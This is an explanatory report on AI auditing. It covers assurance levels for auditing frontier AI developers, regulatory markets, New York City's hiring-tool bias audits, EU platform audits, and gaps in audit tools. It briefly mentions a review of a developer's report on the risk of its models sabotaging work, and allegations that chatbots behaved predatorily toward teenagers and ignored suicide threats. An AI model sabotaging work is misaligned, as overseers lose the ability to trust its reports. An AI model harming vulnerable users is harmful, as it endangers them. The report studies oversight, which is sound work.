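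The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the developer. A company may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a riskier internal version with wider permissions. It may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps. And securing the public service does little to protect the model if thieves can copy it from the company's training servers. An auditor who draws a conclusion about the whole from a part that doesn't represent it makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

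Audit conclusions would also have to stay current as the company changes. Under the plan, auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with an extra review after a new release or serious incident. Automated monitoring covers things that can change quickly, such as a model's settings. Auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as a particular model version with particular safeguards. If the company changes one of these conditions in a way that matters, the certificate is invalid until an auditor reviews it again.

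Audits also differ in how much they can establish, so the plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in any conclusion, including the conclusion that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can largely rule out | What could still be wrong | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
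| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies and safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | In use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; several systems, samples of training records, staff interviews | Careless safety work, cherry-picked test results and basic security failures in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
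| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

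AAL-1 was the highest level that audits had reached when the paper appeared. One of the few examples was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more per audit. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, and the paper's dates for them depended on heavy investment beginning soon.

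Developers and auditors have since tried some of the necessary methods. The paper suggests placing auditors inside companies to monitor them continuously, and METR's embedded assessment in March 2026 tested a version of that. In August, AVERI tested Google's Gemini model with prompts that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the prompts keeps a developer from preparing its model for the test and lets auditors ask sensitive questions, such as ones about cyberattacks, without revealing them. But sending prompts to a known model is a small part of what an AAL-3 auditor would have to do.

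The argument from internal use depends most on audits that can find powerful models a company has kept to itself. This requires AAL-3 audits, which nobody could yet perform when the paper appeared. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they cannot rule out undisclosed systems. These lower-level audits would still help with internal models that the company admits to having, which may be most of them.

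### Audits as evidence for later laws

Audits may be worth having even before lawmakers know what rules they want. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, makes this argument. Lawmakers face what the report calls an evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, because AI changes so quickly, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report proposes letting companies design their own risk management, making them disclose the evidence behind it, and having government bodies verify what they say. It presents California's SB 53 as a first attempt at this.

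An audit's information could be valuable even though the audit itself prevents no harm. Suppose legislators think there is a 50 percent chance that some practice is dangerous (all figures here are invented). Banning it would cost $10 billion, and allowing it would cause $40 billion of harm if it is dangerous and none if it isn't. Without more evidence they should ban it, since $10 billion is less than the expected harm of $20 billion. If an audit could first reveal whether the practice is dangerous, they would need the ban only half the time, which would lower the expected cost from $10 billion to $5 billion. The audit would therefore be worth $5 billion.

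But an audit has that value only if legislators learn the result and act on it, which will be hard in California while SB 813 gives the state no right to see auditors' findings. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI and get enough information about serious incidents. It also says that SB 53 should not be the final chapter. This follows from the report's argument, because if verification is meant to inform later policies, somebody has to adopt those policies.

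### Regulatory markets

The most ambitious proposal would make private auditors more like regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023; revised version published in a law journal in 2026), Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures struggle to translate their goals into technical requirements fast enough. When legislatures leave the job to industry standards bodies, private engineers end up making political choices, such as what counts as unfair bias. The public may not be able to read the resulting standards freely. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share them.

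Under their solution, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. AI companies must hire one of these regulators, but they may choose which one and may switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete by being lenient, because a regulator that misses the government's target can lose its licence.

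Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. In their example, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm, whose staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts judges whether the methods of each firm that applies for a license justify high confidence that the model would not help terrorists produce listed toxins. The experts re-examine the firms as the technology changes, and over time they may replace this general principle with precise measures. The prospect of steady business should attract investors and engineers to making AI safe, which currently gets far less money than making it powerful.

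*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the idea as one of its largest sources of inspiration, and California's independent verification organizations resemble it, except that no company has to hire one. Clark works for Anthropic. The proposal would bind Anthropic along with other AI companies, but the company's stake in the rules is a reason to look closely at how the licences would work.

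It has two weaknesses that matter particularly for frontier AI. According to the paper, competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a certain kind of AI, because there would be too few customers to support several regulators. With about five frontier developers, the market would be thin and competition hard to sustain. Having so few developers also makes checking them more efficient and makes it easier for a government to do the job itself.

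The proposal also depends on governments competent enough to judge the private regulators and willing to punish them. Hadfield and Clark point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Their account of China suggests that governments can act faster than the argument assumes. A Chinese standards body has already set specific numerical tests for chatbots, including a requirement to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. However, the tests' effect on the quality of the systems is unknown, and China's government has more direct power over companies than a democratic government does.

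### Necessary, or sufficient?

Secrecy and conflicts of interest are good reasons to think that frontier AI needs audits, or something very like them, because someone independent has to see the evidence. That person could be a government inspector, so these reasons don't show that private auditors are needed. They also leave open what happens after the inspection. Brundage and colleagues write that safety requires adequate standards, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that they do. Audits mainly supply the evidence. They can strengthen the incentives if customers, insurers or courts respond to the findings, but an auditor can't make them respond.

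The upstream argument comes closest to showing that audits could be sufficient, because checking a model would cover every application built on it. But audits would be sufficient only if nearly all serious harm came from things the developer controls and the auditor can see. The warning about abstraction errors counts against this. If safe components can form an unsafe system inside a company, a well-audited model can also become unsafe when combined with a customer's own software, which is why many researchers insist that safety depends on the application. And because every product relies on the same check, a fault the auditor misses spreads to all of them, and customers who trusted the clean report may have skipped their own tests.

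The plan also has gaps in coverage. It is designed mainly for models whose weights stay secret. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards that the auditor examined. Voluntary audits would probably also miss some of the developers that most need them. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing products, so customers have little influence over it. They consider legal mandates as a hedge against such gaps. Audits at the highest levels might be nearly sufficient if they were compulsory for every developer and backed by strict standards and heavy penalties, but much of the effect would then come from the standards and penalties.

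None of these advocates claims that audits are sufficient. Brundage and colleagues also want other safeguards, including whistleblower protection and clear rules on who pays for harm. Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets are "not a magic bullet". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments complement companies' internal safety work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks or protect companies more than people.

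The advocates can more reasonably claim that audits deserve priority. The claim is strongest for powerful models that a developer uses internally, where outsiders have few other ways to learn of a danger before it reaches them. It is weaker for a hiring tool, because the vendor has no weapons secrets to protect, and rejected applicants, employers and regulators can all observe some of the effects. The argument for auditing upstream still has some force if one vendor supplies thousands of employers, but each employer decides which jobs to use the tool for and whether anyone reads the applications it rejects.

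## What have existing audit mandates achieved?

Hiring is also where lawmakers have the most experience with mandatory AI audits. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers have published few audits under it, and researchers can't tell whether it has reduced discrimination. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Auditors have found many breaches of specific duties, such as telling users promptly what the platform decided about content they reported, but have established much less about the platforms' effects on society.

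### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. It places no duty on the vendors who build most of these tools, largely because many are based outside the city's jurisdiction.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the tool. A firm that gives a tool's score 60 percent of the weight and an interview 40 percent needs an audit, but a firm that uses the same tool with the weights reversed doesn't.

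An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one. Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. That is below the four-fifths (0.8) benchmark used in US employment law, and a federal investigator might treat it as a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so the employer may keep using the tool unless another law prevents it. Auditors must calculate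 these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but they need not examine age or disability.

Some tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which may be far from the score an employer requires. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

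The law doesn't ban biased tools, so it relies on publicity. Applicants are supposed to read the audits and avoid employers with unfair tools, and employers are supposed to demand better tools from vendors. This can only work if employers publish the audits and applicants find them.

### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits in the autumn of 2023 as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of them firms that had hired Cornell graduates, and checked the employers' websites and their pages on two job sites. The researchers then verified the results and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed. In total, they found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

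The study can't show whether the employers with no posted audit, about 95 percent of the total, were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have commissioned an audit and still be waiting for it, or have posted one where the students didn't look. It may have received a bad result and hidden it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge such a decision. The missing notices are equally hard to interpret, since an employer may send them privately to applicants and the students did not apply for any jobs.

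A longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more audits. *Auditing the Audits* reports that after hundreds of hours they had found 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. These covered only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. By one industry estimate, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of it may fall outside the law, so it is still unclear how many of them needed an audit.

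The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

The clients' lawyers may well have advised this. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.75 would help the people suing, so the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish.

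Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. Most of the apparent difference from the earlier study could arise because they counted audits rather than individual ratios. The earlier study's 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 9 in every 386 ratios were low, and the low ones were scattered at random, about half of all reports of that size would contain at least one. A company can truthfully say that nearly all of its ratios are above the benchmark even if its tool disadvantages one group of applicants.

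### What the auditors had to work with

The law left auditors to decide much of how they produced an audit's numbers, including how they would get access to a system and what evidence they would collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts about how this went in practice.

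Auditors had difficulty getting data because the employer had to commission the audit, while the vendor often held the data. Some auditors encountered non-disclosure agreements between the two. One described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Another said a client that had shared data sparingly handed over everything once the first results indicated a problem.

The city's guidance also included little detail on which records to use. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that would give "stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male.

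Even an honest auditor often had incomplete data, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 83 percent of audits were missing this information for some applicants, and a few were missing it for more applicants than they included. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have had. If the tool selected *s* of *n* known members of a group, and *x* further applicants did not state their group, the group's true rate lies between

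*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Both figures assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower figure also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the higher one that it selected them all. In the earlier example, the tool selected 30 of 100 women and 40 percent of men. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, the women's rate could be as low as 30/150, or 20 percent, and as high as 80/150, or about 53 percent. With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.33.

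The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme. Under them, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent. Either way, a published ratio of 0.85 may be weak evidence that the tool meets the benchmark.

Some audits used no real applicants. The rules allow invented test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, and in at least one, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. Readers can learn almost nothing from such results about how a tool treats people.

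Auditors could also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Pfizer and two others had published numbers from the same analyses. Pooling gives an auditor more applicants to count, but it can hide what happens at any one company, which may, for example, set a much higher cut-off score than the others.

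Companies still advertised their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't say how many applicants it covered. One auditor issued "pass" verdicts even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. These are fairly clear cases of audit-washing, the use of a weak audit to make a system look acceptable.

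The law did some good. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that it gave companies a reason to adopt broader practices for using AI responsibly, and one said the audits had given clients a single document describing their AI system. Another compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but improves later ones. Some employers stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

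### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. It received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the department's work (Hoodline, 2026).

The review gives good reasons to doubt that the small number means employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's public hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. Applicants also have little basis for a complaint if they don't know that a tool was used or whether the law covers it.

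The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The department has limited technical expertise. It had an agreement with the city's technology office for help evaluating tools, but didn't use it for these decisions.

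In its reply, the department said that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because null compliance makes such evidence very hard to get without an investigation. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of outside expertise. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the review closely matches DLA Piper's.

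The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's plan for regulating AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws. A separate law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

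These changes could make the department much better at catching employers that ignore the law, but they don't alter the law's definition of a covered tool or add a passing score.

### Europe's platform audits

The Digital Services Act makes clear who is covered. The European Commission designates each very large platform or search engine, defined as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and publishes the list. Each designated service must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the service complies with all its duties under the Act. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) quotes this term, which financial auditors also use.

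Unlike New York's auditors, these auditors must reach a verdict. Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific fixes and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that explains how it is carrying them out, or justifies not doing so and describes what it is doing instead. It must publish that report within three months of receiving the audit.

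Nearly all the audits have reached at least one negative conclusion. The first round, published in late 2024, covered 19 services, and only Wikipedia's report contained no negative conclusions, according to the trade magazine Compact. In the second, a year later, 19 platforms received negative opinions, Snapchat a positive opinion with comments, and the adult webcam site Stripchat a fully positive one. Two newly designated services, Temu and XNXX.com, had not published a report by December 2025, according to KPMG, which has an interest in the subject because it audited TikTok in the first round.

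One negative conclusion on any duty makes the whole audit opinion negative, so the overall opinions make compliance look worse than it is. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful. In the second round, auditors most often failed platforms on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to appeal. According to KPMG, 43 percent of reports had a negative conclusion on this duty.

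A test by HateAid (2025), a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse, supports the auditors' findings here. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported illegal content to large platforms, followed up through their complaint systems, and found serious deficiencies. Auditors assess this kind of duty well because they can sample user reports and check whether each person received an answer.

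The Act's broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, had very different results. They require platforms to assess the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and public health, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Act doesn't define how much risk to an election is acceptable or how to measure it.

The first-round auditors mostly checked paperwork. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that they looked at whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Most of their opinions on these two articles were positive, some with comments, and X was the only provider to receive a negative one. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that the platforms supplied some of the benchmarks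 themselves. Illinois lawmakers have since chosen a similar arrangement for frontier AI, in which auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan.

The pattern probably arises because it is easier to fail a company for breaking a precise rule than for managing a vague risk badly. It seems unlikely to arise because platforms are better at protecting elections than at answering complaints.

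Auditors also issued four disclaimers, in which they declined to give an opinion, to providers that the Commission was already investigating over systemic risks. They may have wanted to avoid prejudging the regulator's decision. As a result, the public learned least from the audits where the Commission had the most serious doubts.

It is harder to establish what platforms changed as a result. They do respond formally. Google, for example, published a report on how it was implementing its second audit. But a platform that corrected nine faults out of ten would still receive a negative opinion, so platforms could have made a lot of progress without it showing in the overall verdicts. The results for individual duties suggest they made little. KPMG found that platforms still struggled in the second round with their terms and conditions, their handling of reports from users, and their transparency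 reports.

There is also little sign of progress on the broader risks. The civil liberties group Liberties compared the platforms' first and second sets of risk assessments and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate. The platforms wrote these assessments themselves, and they are not audits, but better assessments would have been an early sign that the audits were working.

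The Commission has obtained some results by means other than audits. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information from the Commission, which led to 15 investigations. Three of these had ended, two with binding commitments from the company and one with a fine. There are no comparable figures on what platforms did in response to their auditors, so it is not possible to say which route accomplished more.

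### What a better law could fix

Most of the problems with New York's law come from how it was drafted. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. If a company known to use such a tool had no published audit, researchers could then treat that as a likely violation. The city could also require employers to file every audit in a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues propose, and to keep old audits available, since some employers now replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Requiring vendors to share data would also help, though a state or national government might have to impose that requirement.

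The narrow definition resulted partly from lobbying. People involved in the drafting told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had pushed to weaken it, while civil society groups warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers exempt themselves. The city could have adopted better drafting in 2023 but chose not to.

Requiring a passing score is less straightforward. If the city set a minimum ratio of 0.8, the employer in the earlier example could no longer publish its 0.75 and carry on as before. But it would have more reason to look for an auditor who could get 0.81 by selecting different data, so the city would also need strict rules about which data count. Another proposal would shield employers from lawsuits based on their published audits. More employers would probably publish, but applicants could lose some of their best evidence of discrimination.

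Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, without requiring an audit (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows parts of New York's framework but requires notices instead of bias audits. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's testing for bias when they decide a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test, although they can keep a bad result to themselves unless someone sues.

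Some difficulties would remain under any audit law. Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and those who decline may differ from those who answer. Small groups are a problem even when everyone answers. If five Native Hawaiians apply and the tool selects two, their selection rate is 40 percent, and one more selection would raise it to 60. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the impact ratios were missing for this reason. The missing ratios would be too unstable to mean much even if auditors had to publish them. Pooling data from many employers would make them more stable, but would again hide what any one employer does.

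Europe's duties are vague partly because of how they were drafted. The Commission could specify which tests a platform must run or which safeguards it must have, and auditors could then check for them. Specifying an acceptable effect on an election would be much harder. Experts would have to agree on how to measure the effect, and then someone with political authority would have to decide how much is too much, neither of which an auditor can do.

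Audits of hiring tools also don't compare the tool with the people who would otherwise make the decision, which is the comparison that matters most to an applicant. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply with Local Law 144. Whether its applicants are better off depends on how fair its recruiters are, and the law does not require anyone to audit those recruiters.

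## Which harms can today's audit tools find, and which do they miss?

New York's auditors had a formula, the impact ratio, that suited their task. Auditors have many such tools for measuring what a system does, but far fewer for discovering harms that nobody has reported. Tests of a system's output also reveal little about how people use it or how it changes society over the years. Better tools could close some of these gaps, but others involve questions that no measurement can answer.

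### What the tools are for

Birhane and the four colleagues who co-wrote the audit review also published a survey of audit tools in 2024. They interviewed 35 people who carry out audits and catalogued 435 tools, counting anything from software to a checklist or a statement of principles. They sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit.

| Stage | Tools | What the tools help an auditor do | Example |
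|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 45 | Choose which systems and harms to investigate | AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm |
| Standards | 194 | Decide what to expect of the system | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure | 13 | Examine a model or data through access its operator provides | A US government test programme for face recognition |
| Data collection | 43 | Gather evidence about how the system behaves with real or simulated users | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets, which used data donated by viewers |
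| Performance analysis | 126 | Measure and explain the system's behaviour | IBM's AI Fairness 360 |
| Audit communication | 2 | Present the results to a wider audience | Google's Facets, which displays datasets visually |
| Advocacy | 14 | Organise pressure for change | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, for people fighting algorithmic benefit cuts |

The counts add up to 437, probably because a few tools serve more than one stage. Nearly three-quarters of the tools are for setting standards or analysing performance. Only 61, or 14 percent, help auditors discover harms, communicate results or press for change. The researchers concluded that the field had concentrated on evaluation and neglected much of the work needed to hold anyone accountable.

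The interviews also support the conclusion that there is a shortage. Counts alone would be weak evidence of one, since one good incident database may be more useful than fifty checklists. Auditors said that finding a system's harms required working with the people it affects, and that they often lacked the means to do so. Outside auditors might not even know which AI systems an organisation was using. Incident databases help, but they mostly record harm after it has happened, often from second-hand reports. Auditors also wanted tools for communication and advocacy, but mostly did not have them.

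Even the stages with many tools had gaps. Many of the tools for setting standards are statements of principles, and only 8 percent include any code or data. One auditor worried that policymakers were adopting the language of audits without first answering "What are we auditing for?" The tools for analysing performance mostly measure accuracy or fairness, or try to explain a model's decisions. Very few support qualitative work. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, which draws on the same interviews, adds that evaluation tools often test a model in only one language and outside any realistic context. A chatbot that passes such a test in English could still give bad advice in Swahili.

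### What researchers have built since

Several newer projects try to fill the gap in discovering harms. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system that helps ordinary users look for problems in generative AI and report them to its developers. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes the PHAWM project, which provides workbenches for auditors without AI expertise. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), researchers designed audit tools together with educators in Hawaii. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) looks for new harms in social media posts, where complaints may appear before anyone files a formal report.

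Other projects improve testing. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) offers a way to check a language model for bias with fewer queries, which helps journalists and charities that can't afford many. *AISPA* (2026) lets users examine an application's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model behind its product. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) considers how people and AI could share the auditing of generative systems.

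These projects do much less for communication and advocacy. WeAudit's reports go to developers, who may ignore them. There is also little evidence about which tools work. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that researchers mostly asked whether such tools were easy to use, and seldom whether the tools changed how anyone develops AI.

### Harms in the output

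Auditors are best at finding harms they can measure in a system's output. In *Gender Shades*, for example, the researchers knew the right answer for each photograph they tested, so every stage of the audit could work. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits the study with leading to fairer systems.

When an audit of this kind goes wrong, the cause is often the choice of standard. In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a tool to flag borrowers who will default. In group A, 50 of 100 borrowers will default, and in group B, 20 of 100 will. In both groups, the tool flags 80 percent of the defaulters and wrongly flags 20 percent of everyone else.

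| | Defaulters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50, or 80 percent |
| Group B | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 16 of 32, or 50 percent |

The tool's error rates are the same for both groups, so an auditor who compares only those will miss that its flags are correct much less often for group B. An auditor could compare the share of defaulters the tool misses, the share of non-defaulters it flags, and the share of its flags that are correct. As long as the tool catches some defaulters and flags some people wrongly, no adjustment can make all three equal across groups that default at different rates, so somebody has to decide which matters most.

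The dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, was largely about which measure of fairness to use. According to *Fairness Audits as Theater*, the news organisation ProPublica objected that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and the developer replied that its predictions were similarly accurate for both. The essay argues that an auditor paid by the company will tend to choose a measure that the company passes.

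Developers also leave many measurable harms unreported. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The researchers scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for these subjects, which excluded any source that ignored all of them. The scores also measure how fully a test was reported, not how good the test was.

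The decline in reporting within companies is harder to explain away. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported on bias in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its most recent one, with similar trends at Google and Anthropic. One person at a for-profit developer said that in the current political climate bias was "something we downplay". Outsiders can make up for this by testing the models for bias themselves. They can't do the same for harms that occur while a company is making or running a model, because testing a chatbot's answers won't reveal how much electricity its training used or how the company treated the workers who labelled its data. Only about 8 percent of the developers' reports included any information about those workers or content moderators.

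### Harms that appear in use

Some harms depend on what people do with the output. Suppose a diagnostic tool is wrong about 10 patients in every 100 (again, invented figures). A doctor who checks its answers carefully might miss four of those errors, while one who has come to trust the tool might miss nine. An audit of the tool's performance would give the same result for both doctors, even though the second doctor's patients suffer more than twice as many errors. The audit misses this difference because it measures only the tool, and the harm also depends on the doctor.

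Even a correct output can do harm. A face recognition search may correctly return the closest match in a police database, but if the culprit's photograph isn't there, that match is an innocent person. Whether that person gets arrested depends on how the police treat the result.

Chatbots that adapt to their users are especially hard to audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a CBS News report in which families alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had engaged in predatory behaviour with teenagers and ignored suicide threats. An auditor who opens a new account and asks a few hundred separate questions may never see how the same chatbot behaves after months of conversation with a lonely teenager. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing methods can miss such harms. The audit fails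 at data collection because much of the evidence is in private conversations.

### Slow and collective harms

Birhane and colleagues argue that audits can't address every serious effect of AI. Their examples are the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power, both of which develop gradually.

Audits can miss the deterrent effect of live facial recognition, which police have used in London. If someone stays away from a demonstration because the cameras might identify them, the system has no photograph of them and makes no mistake about them. An auditor could therefore find the system perfectly accurate even if it kept many people away. A survey could ask people whether they had stayed at home, but researchers would also need to know how many would have come without the cameras. The audit fails first at collecting this data. Even with the data, it would need a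 standard for how much deterrence is acceptable.

The main obstacle to auditing for concentrated power is the lack of an accepted standard. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, led by Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the final report in 2020 was scathing and said that Facebook's choices left the US election exposed to interference. But the journalist Casey Newton pointed out that even if Facebook adopted every recommendation, nearly every dilemma would still come down to one person, who oversaw the communications of 1.73 billion people a day. The auditors could criticise his decisions, but they had no accepted standard for judging whether anyone should have that much power, and auditors have no special authority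 to set one.

### Harms nobody has reported yet

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped photographs for the site's previews often favoured white faces over Black ones. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes how they began testing it in public with their own photographs. The company's own process had missed the problem at the harms discovery stage.

Once someone had noticed the problem, anyone could easily measure it by giving the software a picture of two people and seeing which face it kept. Twitter later offered outsiders a bounty for finding further faults. Many unforeseen harms are probably also hard to think of but simple to test, so better discovery tools could help a lot. They would help much less with surveillance, where people identified the harm long ago but still can't measure it well.

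### Academics, journalists and campaigners

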